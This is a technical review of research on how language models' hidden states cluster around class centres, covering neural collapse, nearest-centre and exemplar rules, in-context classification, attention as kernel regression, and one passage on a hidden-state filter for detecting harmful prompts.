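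The model and the rule agreed far more often than they would by chance, though chance agreement is very low with so many tokens. Agreement generally rose with model size and further training, although at some depths, widening the models stopped increasing agreement until they had trained for longer. Models that agreed more with the rule also tended to predict better. Among 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new stories.

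The label vectors, however, did not line up with the class centres. Their average alignment rose with more passes through the training data but showed no clear trend with width or depth. Neural collapse would produce agreement by aligning the two sets of vectors, so something else must explain the growing agreement.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a theory for a model so flexible that training can place the hidden state of each context anywhere, in a space with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. The theory uses a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token follows that context somewhere in the training data and 0 otherwise, minus the average of its column. In this analysis, after long training, the output layer's label vectors and the hidden states together approximately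 factor the table. The main patterns in the table become directions in the space of hidden states, and the model learns the strongest patterns first.

In one small dataset, the sentences have the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. These categories emerge without anyone giving them to the model, because words for similar things can follow similar contexts.

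A smaller example shows that the label vectors in this theory need not point at the class centres. Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "tulip" and "rose". One context allows either animal, another allows either flower, and four more allow one word each. Factoring the table gives one direction that separates animals from flowers and another that separates cats from dogs. In those two directions:

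- the label vector for "cat" is (0.66, 0.71)
- the hidden state of the context that allows either animal is (0.76, 0)
- the hidden state of the context that allows only "cat" is (0.38, 0.71)

If we count each context once, the class centre for "cat" is the average of the two hidden states, (0.57, 0.35). It points about 15 degrees away from the label vector. Averaging gives extra weight to the stronger pattern, the split between animals and flowers.

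The logits and the nearest centre still agree in this example. Both favour "cat" for the context that allows only "cat", and both give a tie between "cat" and "dog" for the context that allows either animal. Something similar may have happened in Wu and Papyan's models, though the theory assumes far more dimensions than those models had. The 15-degree gap disappears if every context allows exactly one word and each word has the same number of contexts. All the patterns are then equally strong, and the theory gives the geometry of neural collapse.

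### What keeps the hidden states apart

Larger models are also far from collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) studied 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It computed a centre for each common token and sorted the centres into ten groups of nearby tokens. This grouping splits the total variation among the hidden states one layer before the last into three parts.

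In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variation was among hidden states that precede the same token. Differences between tokens in the same group accounted for 4% to 11%, and differences between groups for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where 69% of the variation was among hidden states that precede the same token and 28% was between groups, whose centres lay almost along a single line. The shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

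This seems to conflict with Wu and Papyan, who found that variation within classes fell sharply as their models grew. Their measure may partly explain the conflict, because it divides the spread within classes by the fourth power of the distance between centres. Doubling every hidden state multiplies the spread by 4 and the fourth power by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter even though relative positions don't change. Abrahao found that a measure of this form had created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the work. In Wu and Papyan's models, the centres also moved farther from their average as the models got wider. Their agreement results don't have this problem, because agreement is a share of tokens.

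Abrahao also withdrew the earlier version's evidence of collapse at the level of token groups. The average cosine between the ten group centres was about −0.10, close to the −1/9 that neural collapse requires. But ten vectors measured from their own average add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine must be exactly −1/9, whatever the model has learned. Random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

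Wu and Papyan treated collapse as something that models approach as they improve. Abrahao argues that some variation remains because the model needs it to store information about the context. For example, the odds a model gives to "he" over "she" depend on the hidden state h only through the difference between the two logits, (w_he − w_she)·h. If every context that calls for a pronoun had the same hidden state, the model would give the same odds in a story about a king as in a story about a queen.

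For a group of two tokens, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread. Let D be the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, q the average probability of the first token given that one of the two comes next, and R an upper limit on the distance between the two label vectors. Let I be the amount of information, in natural-log units, that the hidden state provides about which of the two tokens the model will favour. Then

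D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

The proof has three steps. If the context is informative, the probabilities must vary across contexts. The probabilities can't change much unless the difference between the logits changes, because the curve relating them has a slope of at most 1/4. That difference can't change much unless the hidden states move or the label vectors are far apart.

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 88% in half of the contexts and 12% in the other half, and the label vectors are 2 apart. The logit difference must then be about 2 in the first half and −2 in the second. This requires the hidden states to be at least 1 from their mean on either side, so D is at least 1. The formula gives a weaker lower bound of about 0.33.

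Abrahao tested a more direct version of the inequality, which sets a minimum for the variation in the logit difference, on 286 pairs of tokens from four models. This version is proved, so it held for every pair. Pairs with more information in their contexts also had more variation in their logit differences, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The variation was typically about 21 times the minimum, so the minimum predicts the order of the pairs much better than the amount of variation.

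The proof leaves most of the measured variation unexplained, because the largest part is variation within tokens, which the lower limit doesn't require. A model could satisfy the limit by putting all the "he" contexts at one point and all the "she" contexts at another. For groups of more than two tokens, the limit is still a conjecture. Across groups of tokens, Abrahao found that the spread between token centres rose with the information in the context, while the variation within tokens showed no such relationship. Some variation within tokens is unavoidable, because "he" can come next both where the model gives it a 60% probability and where it gives it 99%, and those two contexts must have different hidden states.

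The nearest-centre rule could still hold, because hidden states can vary a lot and still be closer to their own centre than to any other. But the limit rules out complete collapse within a group of tokens when the choice between them depends on context. Complete collapse would have been the simplest reason to expect the output layer and the nearest-centre rule to agree everywhere.

### How the groups change during training

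*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) used artificial languages to study whether training eventually erases the similarities between classes. In the simplest language, inputs such as "dark red, small circle" had labels such as "red circle", and each input also contained its own identification number. Early in training, the hidden states reflected shared features. Those for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. With enough capacity and training, this structure faded and the classes moved towards being equally far apart, as neural collapse predicts.

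In the Pythia language models, however, Abrahao found that the share of variation between token groups peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2 followed a similar course, falling from 20% early in training to 8%, then rising to 12% before easing to 11%.

Abrahao argues that training never removes the differences between groups because they remain useful for predicting the next token. The length of training could also matter. Zhao and colleagues repeated the same examples for up to 10,000 passes and caution that fresh data, which is closer to how language models train, may change the outcome. Abrahao ran no experiment to distinguish these explanations. The Pythia model with one billion parameters showed an overall decline after its peak instead of a recovery.

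## Do hidden states gather around class centres, and does the model choose the nearest one?

Wu and Papyan treated tokens as classes, but when a language model sorts film reviews, each class is a group of texts, and researchers can compute a centre for each group. Hidden states gather around these centres closely enough that choosing the nearest centre often labels texts more accurately than the model does. This difference in accuracy is evidence that the model isn't using the nearest-centre rule, because if it were, it would be just as accurate.

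### Labelling by the nearest average

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* uses a nearest-centre method called Hidden Calibration. Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unlabelled text. The method averages the last hidden states of 16 such prompts to get each class centre. It then puts a new text in a prompt of the same form and gives it the label of the centre closest to that prompt's last hidden state.

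The experiments covered six models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranging from GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion parameters to a version of Llama 2 with 34 billion. The ten datasets included news stories sorted by topic, reviews of restaurants and laptops, lines of poetry and tweets. The measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that a rule finds with the share of the rule's guesses for that class that are right.

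Hidden Calibration generally scored about 20% higher than the strongest alternative, and in some settings about twice as high as the model's own labels. These are the averages over the ten datasets for the smallest Llama 2 model, with four solved examples in each prompt:

| Source of the label | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The model's own choice among the label tokens | 38 |
| The best correction of the label probabilities | 44 |
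| The three most similar labelled texts, compared by the probabilities of all tokens | 51 |
| The nearest class centre, using last hidden states | 60 |

Hidden Calibration needs labelled texts to compute its centres, but the alternatives that use such texts got the same number. In a test on the OPT-2.7B model, it outperformed the alternatives with even one text per class. Adding the same number of labelled texts to the prompt, as solved examples, didn't improve the model's own labels as much.

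### Where the model's boundary lies

A model that chose the nearest of these centres would have given every text the same label as the rule, and so would have had the same score. The scores differed, so the model was doing something else, although it could have used the rule successfully on its hidden states. This conclusion applies only to centres computed in this way. With two labels, the output layer always matches a nearest-prototype rule for some pair of points, but those points aren't the averages of the two classes.

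A plot in the paper shows the difference by projecting OPT-2.7B's last hidden states for 2,048 prompts about restaurant reviews onto the two directions in which they vary most. The positive and negative reviews form two clouds. The boundary halfway between their centres separates the clouds fairly well, but the model's own boundary runs at an angle to it and cuts through them. The model's boundary is always perpendicular to w₊ − w₋, the difference between the two label vectors, and that difference doesn't point from one cloud to the other. Under complete neural collapse, the two boundaries would coincide.

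A boundary can also be correctly angled but in the wrong place. Researchers have long known that models tend to give certain labels higher probabilities, even when the text is blank, and they correct for this by rescaling or shifting the label probabilities. With two labels, each correction only changes how much one logit must exceed the other, so it moves the boundary without turning it, although the paper describes some of these corrections as also turning the boundary by a limited amount.

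For film reviews, moving the boundary between the two labels was enough to match Hidden Calibration. With eight solved examples, OPT-2.7B scored 60 using its original label probabilities, up to 87 using corrected ones, and 86 using Hidden Calibration. The two label vectors already differed in a direction that helped separate the classes, and the model's main problem was a bias toward one label. For restaurant reviews, which had three labels, the model scored 21 with its original label probabilities and no more than 24 with any correction of them, but 64 with Hidden Calibration.

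Label vectors can't line up with every set of centres, because the centres for the same labels differ between datasets. In the paper's test, centres for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" were computed on one dataset and used on another. Centres from laptop and restaurant reviews worked fairly well for each other, with gains of 21 and 29 points over the model's own labels, compared with 37 and 39 points for centres from the same dataset. Transfers involving financial news or tweets changed the score by −4 to +10 points. A single stored prototype of "positive" would therefore fit some of these datasets badly, at least if it had to match the average hidden state.

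The model's own labels sometimes scored higher than Hidden Calibration's. On financial news with no solved examples, OPT-2.7B scored 47 and Hidden Calibration 43. On a set of online posts where 87% had the same label, Llama 3 8B scored 24 and Hidden Calibration 21. But always giving the most common label would also score about 23 on those posts, so the model may not have been distinguishing between them at all. In both cases, the different scores mean that the model and the nearest-centre rule labelled some inputs differently.

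### Separable but not aligned

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) analyse the accuracy of a model's labels in terms of two conditions, separability and alignment. Separability is how well the best flat boundary could divide the hidden states of different classes. Alignment is how closely the direction that separates the classes matches the difference between their label vectors. Good alignment also requires the correct label to get a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

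Hidden states can gather around class centres without the model choosing the nearest one. Suppose the hidden states of positive reviews lie near (1, 3) and those of negative reviews near (1, −3), so the second number separates them perfectly. If w₊ − w₋ is (1, 0), the logit of "positive" is about 1 higher than that of "negative" for every review, and the model calls them all positive. If w₊ − w₋ is instead (1, 1), the same hidden states make the logit of "positive" about 4 higher for positive reviews and 2 lower for negative ones, so the model labels every review correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy can't exceed the best possible separability and that perfect alignment reaches this limit.

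They measured both quantities at every layer of seven models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. To measure separability, they fitted a logistic classifier, a standard linear probe, to some of the hidden states and tested it on the rest. For one of their measures of alignment, they applied the output layer directly to an earlier layer's hidden states, skipping the layers in between, and recorded how often the top token was the correct label.

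In prompts with eight solved examples, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low there and then rose sharply. In Llama 2 70B, on a dataset of film reviews, the main directions of variation corresponded to irrelevant tokens at layer 20. At layer 21, "negative" was the second most probable token for one of the main directions. In most later layers, the model kept directions related to the labels and removed others, although the last few layers partly reversed this.

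Solved examples helped mainly by improving alignment. Prompts with and without them differed by 80% in accuracy but only slightly in separability. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 barely changed separability but continued to improve alignment. Replacing the labels in the examples with symbols such as "@" and "#" lowered accuracy and weakened the late rise in alignment.

Part of the 80% gap comes from how the study counts correct answers. The label must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so a model that describes a review as "good" is marked wrong if the label is "positive". Without examples, a model may recognise a good review but answer with the wrong word. Hidden Calibration's comparison with the model's own labels is less affected by this, because it considers only the label tokens. It still found poor alignment, so word choice can't be the whole explanation.

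### Which attention heads produce each one

Yang and colleagues linked the two stages to two kinds of attention head. Suppose a prompt contains "I don't like it. Answer: negative" and ends with "I like it. Answer:". At the final colon, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it, "Answer". An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so it attends to "negative", which followed the earlier colon.

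The researchers ranked all the heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, then disabled the top 10% of one kind at a time. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads. These were the accuracies:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| Random heads | 79.1% |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% |
| Induction heads | 2.5% |

Disabling the previous-token heads greatly reduced separability. Disabling the induction heads left separability largely intact but severely reduced alignment. The resulting accuracy of 2.5% is far below what guessing among the labels would give, so the model must mostly have been producing tokens that were not labels.

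Yang and colleagues conclude that previous-token heads bring information about the new text into its last hidden state, while induction heads copy in information about the examples' labels. Adding the induction heads' output to the hidden states of prompts without examples raised accuracy substantially. These interventions show that the heads help arrange the hidden states, but not that any part of the model compares distances to class centres, and copying labels doesn't require such a comparison.

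In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch between how hidden states are arranged and what the model answers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences expressing joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise, and asked a model to name the emotion. They then measured manifold capacity, which estimates how easily flat boundaries could divide the classes and does not depend on the model's label vectors.

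With five solved examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples were in the prompt, but capacity hardly changed. Even in the worst runs, capacity was higher than with only an instruction listing the five emotions, although the instruction alone generally gave better accuracy than a few examples did. In another test, the solved examples used the wrong names consistently, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences. The model didn't learn the new names well, but its hidden states separated the emotions about as well as with the correct names.

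The studies differ on whether examples improve separability. Yang and colleagues found little change, but Kirsanov and colleagues found higher capacity with examples than with an instruction. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* also found that adding examples to the prompt moved hidden states closer to their class centres in most of the models it tested, but not in GPT-2 XL.

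Differences between the measures may explain some of the disagreement. A fitted linear probe can ignore variation in the hidden states that is unrelated to class, so it may already do well without examples. The nearest-centre rule weights every direction equally, so it may improve more when that variation shrinks.

### How much spread the rule can tolerate

The nearest-centre rule can work even when classes aren't compact. Suppose the rule has to choose between classes A and B for a member of A. Only the member's position along the line joining the two centres affects the result, because moving perpendicular to that line changes both squared distances by the same amount. The rule makes an error when the member is more than halfway to B's centre along that line.

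If positions along the line follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the error rate depends only on

signal-to-noise ratio = D / (2s)

A ratio of 1 gives an error rate of 16%, and a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%.

The number of dimensions matters because the total spread of a class may be shared among many directions. Suppose two class centres are 4 apart and members lie about 10 from their own centre. If the spread is equal in 25 dimensions, the standard deviation in each is 10/√25 = 2, and the error rate is 16%. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is 10/√100 = 1, and the error rate falls to 2.3%. The nearest-centre rule then labels nearly all members correctly, even though they are much farther from their own centre than the two centres are from each other.

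This advantage disappears if much of the spread lies along the line between the centres. With the same total spread and a standard deviation of 4 along that line, the ratio is 0.5 and the error rate is 31%.

Researchers also have to estimate the centres from a limited number of texts, and the average of a few members can be far from the true centre when a class is widely spread. In the example with 100 dimensions, the error rate is 2.3% with exact centres, about 7% with centres estimated from 16 members per class, and about 33% with one member per class.

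In 2022, Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky derived a general formula for this kind of learning from a few examples. The signal is the squared distance between the class centres, relative to the spread of the class. One part of the noise shrinks with more examples and more dimensions, and another grows when the class spreads along the line between the centres. The formula also accounts for classes of unequal spread. The estimated centre of a widely spread class tends to be less accurate, which makes items look farther from it and favours the tighter class.

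Dimension plays a different role in Kirsanov and colleagues' measurements. Instructions raised capacity mainly by reducing the number of dimensions along which each class varied and by changing how the classes were arranged relative to each other. If the total spread stayed the same, having fewer dimensions would hurt the nearest-centre rule unless the spread moved away from the line between the centres. A rise in capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that the nearest-centre rule works better.

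### A distance that allows for uneven spread

When a class varies much more in some directions than in others, Mahalanobis distance can work better than straight-line distance. It treats a difference as small if hidden states often vary that much in the same direction. For a hidden state h and a class centre μ, it is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each number in the hidden states varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, we can calculate the distance by dividing the difference in each number by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

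Suppose hidden states have two numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The centre of safe prompts is (0, 0), the centre of unsafe prompts is (4, 3), and a new prompt is at (4, 0.5):

| | Safe centre | Unsafe centre |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The prompt is closer to the unsafe centre by straight-line distance but closer to the safe centre by Mahalanobis distance, because a difference of 4 in the first number is common within a class, while a difference of 2.5 in the second is rare. If both classes follow bell curves with this spread, switching to Mahalanobis distance reduces the error rate from about 22% to about 6%.

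Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use this distance to detect harmful requests before a model answers them. At each layer, they compute one centre for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, using the vector at the last token. The two classes share a covariance matrix. They use a prompt's distances to the two centres to calculate, at each layer, the probability that it is harmful. They combine these probabilities using weights fitted to labelled prompts, and many layers get a weight of zero.

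The method averaged an F1 score of 88.3 across eight collections of prompts with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Two earlier methods that also used the model's internal states scored 82.1 and 84.5. The method scored 90.2 with OLMo 2 7B, slightly above the 88.9 of WildGuard, the best separate safety model in the comparison. The method flagged about 1% of harmless prompts and needed about 1,000 labelled prompts to match the separate safety models.

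The good results come partly from the covariance matrix and the fitted weights, which, like the two centres, use information from the labelled prompts. Within one layer, the boundary between two classes with a shared covariance matrix is flat, as it is with straight-line distance. A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, but it fits the boundary's direction without having to compute centres. The method's success is therefore evidence that harmfulness can be read from the hidden states, much as a linear probe's success would be.

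The filter also predicts whether people would call a prompt harmful, not whether the model will refuse it. Developers add such filters because models sometimes answer harmful prompts. A model's hidden state might therefore be close to the unsafe centre even when the model complies.

### Centres compared with individual members

A nearest-centre rule can succeed even if an exemplar rule would do just as well, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried both on the same vectors in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". Each prompt began with solved examples, and the researchers took the vector from the second-to-last layer just before the model gave the word.

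They then sorted 962 of these objects into 23 categories that people had assigned, such as animals and food. For the prototype rule, they averaged the vectors in each category to get its centre, then assigned each object to the category with the closest centre. They left the object being tested out of its own category's average because it would have pulled the centre towards itself.

Their exemplar rule compared each object with all the others. If d is one minus the similarity between two objects, each comparison counted as exp(−βd), and the rule chose the category with the highest average. The researchers tried values of β from a millionth to 10,000 and kept the best, which was 100. At that value, an increase of 0.01 in d reduces an object's influence by about 63%, so the closest members have most of the influence. With 48 solved examples in the prompt, the results were:

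| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest centre | 90.9% |
| Exemplar | 87.5% |

The nearest-centre rule was also more accurate with an older set of category labels, scoring 92.4% against the exemplar rule's 88.6%. The exemplar rule's β was chosen for accuracy on the task, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain its lower score. But both rules categorised most objects correctly, and a lead of three or four points doesn't show that the model itself stores centres.

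Which kind of rule scores higher can also change when the vectors are different. The Hidden Calibration experiments applied both kinds of rule to the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. With the smallest Llama 2 model and four solved examples, comparison with the three nearest texts scored 51 and comparison with class centres scored 50. With OPT-2.7B and eight examples, they scored 44 and 45.

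In Xu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy depended more on the quality of the vectors than on the choice of rule. With 24 solved examples, the nearest-centre rule was 90.6% accurate on Llama's vectors but only 77.9% accurate on vectors from FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Even simple word vectors therefore contained some of the structure needed to sort objects, but it was easier to extract from the language model's vectors.

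Neither rule was tested against the model's own categories. The model had to name the moon, not classify it, and people supplied the 23 categories afterwards. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text.

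## Given examples in the prompt, does a model average them or compare with each one?

A language model could build prototypes from labeled examples in its prompt. Given reviews labeled positive or negative, it could average the reviews in each category and give a new review the label of the closer average. Or it could keep the examples separate and compare the new review with each of them, as people do according to exemplar theory.

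The most direct test compared models' answers with those of two simulated learners. The learner that averages the examples predicted the answers better than the one that compares the input with each example, but the second learner's settings made it act much like the first. Experiments on attention heads suggest a mixture, in which the model keeps a separate entry for each example but uses little from it except the example's class.

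### Categories made from the model's own hidden states

A model that labels reviews correctly may be using what it learned about sentiment in training rather than the examples in the prompt. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, reduced this problem by making new categories from the model's hidden states. They ran each sentence through the model and averaged the hidden states at one layer. They then chose a direction in the space of these averages and labelled each sentence 1 or 0, depending on whether its average fell above or below the middle along that direction.

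Suppose the averages have two numbers, centred on zero, and a sentence is at (3, −0.2). The sentence gets a 1 if the chosen direction is the first number and a 0 if it is the second.

The directions were the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 32nd, 128th and 512th principal components, numbered from the direction along which the sentences vary most. Most of these overlapped only modestly with the categories that people had assigned to the sentences, such as morally acceptable and unacceptable. Knowing those categories was little help, so a model had to work out the labels from the examples. For comparison, the researchers added a direction from a linear probe fitted to the human labels, where knowing the categories could help.

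Each prompt was a sequence of 500 sentences, each followed by its score of 0 or 1. The researchers read the logits of "0" and "1" after every sentence, so one prompt showed how a model's answers changed as examples accumulated. For each combination of layer and direction, they ran 100 sequences twice, the second time with the labels swapped to balance out any preference a model has for one of the symbols. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on sentences about everyday morality. They also tested one of these models, Qwen3 4B, on five datasets.

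Accuracy rose as examples accumulated, but it depended heavily on which direction the categories were based on. Models learned categories based on the probe's direction or on the 1st, 2nd, 4th or 8th component much faster and better than those based on the 32nd, 128th or 512th. Examples therefore help most when the labels follow a difference that is already prominent in the model's hidden states.

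The researchers also measured how the two classes were arranged in the last layer. Accuracy was higher when the classes had a high manifold capacity, meaning that flat boundaries could easily divide them, and when they varied along fewer dimensions. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
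| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Radius (spread within each class) | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |

Dimension accounts for about 76% of the variation in accuracy in the first column but only 34% in the second. Part of the relationship comes from how the categories were made, because splitting sentences along a high-variance direction puts the two classes far apart before the model has seen any labels. But for these easier directions, capacity also rose and dimension fell as the model saw more examples.

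In Kirsanov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, capacity hardly changed when accuracy did, but the prompts differed only in which examples they used. Xiong and colleagues pooled easy and hard categories and prompts of very different lengths, so capacity and accuracy could vary together much more.

### Six simulated learners

To find out how the models used the examples, Xiong and colleagues simulated six learners on the same sequences. Each learner used the model's last-layer hidden states to predict every sentence's label from the labelled sentences before it.

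| Learner | What it keeps | How it labels a new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The average of each class | By the closer average |
| Exemplar | Every example | By the class with the larger summed similarity |
| Nearest neighbour | Every example | By the single closest example |
| Bayesian class mean | An estimate of each class's average, and its uncertainty | By the closer average, allowing for uncertainty and for how common each label is |
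| Online gradient descent | A flat boundary, which it shifts after each example in proportion to its error | By the side of the boundary |
| Kalman filter | A flat boundary and its uncertainty, which sets the size of each shift | By the side of the boundary |

The prototype learner predicted the models' answers best, both across the eight models and across the five datasets. Extra flexibility doesn't explain this result, because the prototype learner's only adjustable setting was a temperature, which every learner had. For the last three learners in the table, the researchers also tried several other settings and kept whichever fitted best.

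Some of the learners that keep a boundary labelled the sentences more accurately than the models did, using the same hidden states. The models were therefore not making the best use of the information in those states. A simple rule such as averaging would explain this, but so would many other imperfect rules.

The prototype learner agreed only modestly with the models. The researchers plot agreement on a scale from 0.5 to 0.7, and with two equally common labels, guessing would give 0.5. Even the best learner therefore failed to predict at least about 30% of the models' answers. If the averages include the low-variance directions, categories that the models barely learned may explain some of this shortfall. Overall agreement also includes easy sentences, which most of the learners would label the same way.

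### Why the exemplar learner acts like an average

The exemplar learner's worse fit is weak evidence against exemplar theory, because the exemplar and prototype learners use similar formulas. Xiong and colleagues centre the hidden states, scale them to the same length, and divide squared distances by the number of entries, so the squared distance δ between two sentences is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. δ is 2 for unrelated sentences and at most 4. Each example adds exp(−δ) to its class's total, and the class's score is the logarithm of that total.

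A function that turns distance into similarity is called a kernel. This one is wide, meaning that similarity falls slowly with distance. Suppose a class has 250 examples, one at δ = 0.5 from the new sentence and the rest at δ = 2. The closest example adds 0.61 to the total and the other 249 together add 34, so the closest makes up less than 2% of the total. With a kernel five times as steep, exp(−5δ), the closest example would make up 88%.

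When the kernel is wide, we can approximate the total by treating all n examples in a class as if they were at their average squared distance from the new sentence:

exemplar score = log Σ exp(−δⱼ) ≈ log n − average of δⱼ

The average squared distance from a point to the members of a class always equals the squared distance to the class centre plus the spread, which is the members' own average squared distance from that centre. So:

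exemplar score ≈ log n − squared distance to the centre − spread

prototype score = −squared distance to the centre

Both scores depend on the new sentence only through its distance to the centre. The approximation leaves out about half the variance of the δⱼ. If hidden states vary equally in 50 directions, the omitted amount is about 0.04 for each class, and most of it cancels when the two classes are similar.

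The remaining terms give one class a fixed advantage over the other. The spreads should be similar, because the two classes are halves of the same cloud of sentences, but the class sizes can differ enough to change the predictions. After 100 sentences, a split of 55 to 45 or more uneven happens by chance more than a third of the time. At 55 to 45, the larger class gets an advantage of log(55/45), or 0.20. In the example with 50 equal directions, if the labels follow one of them, a typical sentence is only about 0.06 closer to its own centre than to the other. With that split, the exemplar learner would give almost every sentence the more common label.

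Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so class size may matter less than in this example. Still, the exemplar learner may have fitted worse because it favours the more common label, rather than because it keeps individual examples. The Bayesian learner also favours the more common label, and it too fitted worse than the prototype learner, even though it keeps only averages.

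Fitting a temperature doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying both final scores by the same positive number changes the learner's confidence but not its choice of label. Changing the kernel's width can change that choice. Suppose class A has examples at δ = 0.5 and δ = 3, and class B has two at δ = 1. With exp(−δ), the totals are 0.66 for A and 0.74 for B, so the learner chooses B. With exp(−5δ), they are 0.082 and 0.013, so it chooses A.

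The nearest-neighbour learner is an exemplar learner with an extremely narrow kernel, so it depends on a single example, which may be the closest only by chance. Xiong and colleagues did not test an exemplar learner between these two extremes, and a kernel of intermediate width might have fitted the models' answers better than either.

The result is also harder to interpret because a sentence's last-layer hidden states depend on all the examples before it in the prompt. Attention heads may already have compared the sentence with each of those examples and moved its hidden states towards those of examples with the matching label. Class averages would then describe the hidden states well, even though the model had produced them by comparing individual examples. Researchers could check this by giving the learners hidden states from the same sentences outside the prompt.

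### Attention as a vote among examples

The design of attention gives some reason to expect exemplar comparison. At the end of a prompt, an attention head computes a query vector q from the current hidden state and compares it with a key vector kᵢ at each earlier token. It then collects a value vector vᵢ from each token in proportion to the match. Leaving out a constant that scales the dot products:

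output = Σ exp(q·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

If the head attends to the labels of solved examples, and their values identify the labels, the output is a vote weighted by each example's similarity to the new text. When all the keys have the same length, exp(q·k) is proportional to exp(−|q − k|²/2), so similarity falls with distance, as in exemplar models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that attention can be viewed as kernel regression, a statistical method from 1964 that predicts a value as a similarity-weighted average of known values.

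Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for a vote among the prompt's examples in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For each of its 448 attention heads, they weighted each example's vote for its own label by how strongly the head attended to that example. On film reviews, the best head's vote matched 89% of the model's answers. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63% and 84%.

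These figures come from the best of 448 heads. Han and colleagues didn't test whether class averages would predict the answers equally well, or whether changing the attention weights would change the answers. The heads that matched best were in the middle layers, where the keys may already contain each example's class. A head that attends to every example of the right class will reproduce the model's answer even if it ignores other differences between examples.

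Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared the answers of three language models with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary, using the same examples. On average, the models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier. But the researchers had filled each prompt with the labelled texts most similar to the new one, and the classifier took a majority vote among them. They didn't test a nearest-centre classifier, which might have agreed with the models just as often. The models were also doing more than voting. On film reviews with ten examples, the vote was 72% accurate and GPT-4o mini 92%, presumably because it could already recognise sentiment.

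### The same attention formula can average

Attention compares the query with each key separately, but the result can still be equivalent to comparing it with an average. When the dot products are small, exp(q·k) is close to 1 + q·k. Summing this over a class of n examples gives n(1 + q·k̄), where k̄ is the average key, so the individual keys matter only through their average. When the dot products are large, the closest example gets most of the weight. For example, dot products of 0.1 and 0.3 give weights that differ by a factor of 1.2. If training makes the dot products 20 times as large, the factor becomes 55.

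In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained small one-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, with either softmax or linear attention. Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so a class's score depends on the sum of the new item's dot products with the class's examples. Since every class had the same number of examples, this is a prototype rule that measures similarity by dot product. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, gives the same rule when applied to a linear classifier whose weights all start at zero, so a model can be described as both doing gradient descent and matching prototypes.

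The transformers with ordinary attention learned to compare the new item with each example, using a kernel whose width they learned in training. They were more accurate than those with linear attention, which did badly on classes that occupied small regions next to larger ones. When the researchers fixed the kernel's width at a poorly chosen value, they lost much of this advantage. Some of the transformers instead learned to attend to the examples farthest from the new item and rule out their labels.

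In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved that training can make the kernel so narrow that only the closest example counts. Their proof covers a single attention layer trained from a chosen starting point. The training labels were unrelated to an item's position, so class averages were uninformative, and the correct answer was always the label of the closest example. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) constructed a transformer that performs kernel regression exactly, with a kernel of any chosen width. They also trained transformers to predict numerical values and found that the attention weights closely followed such a kernel.

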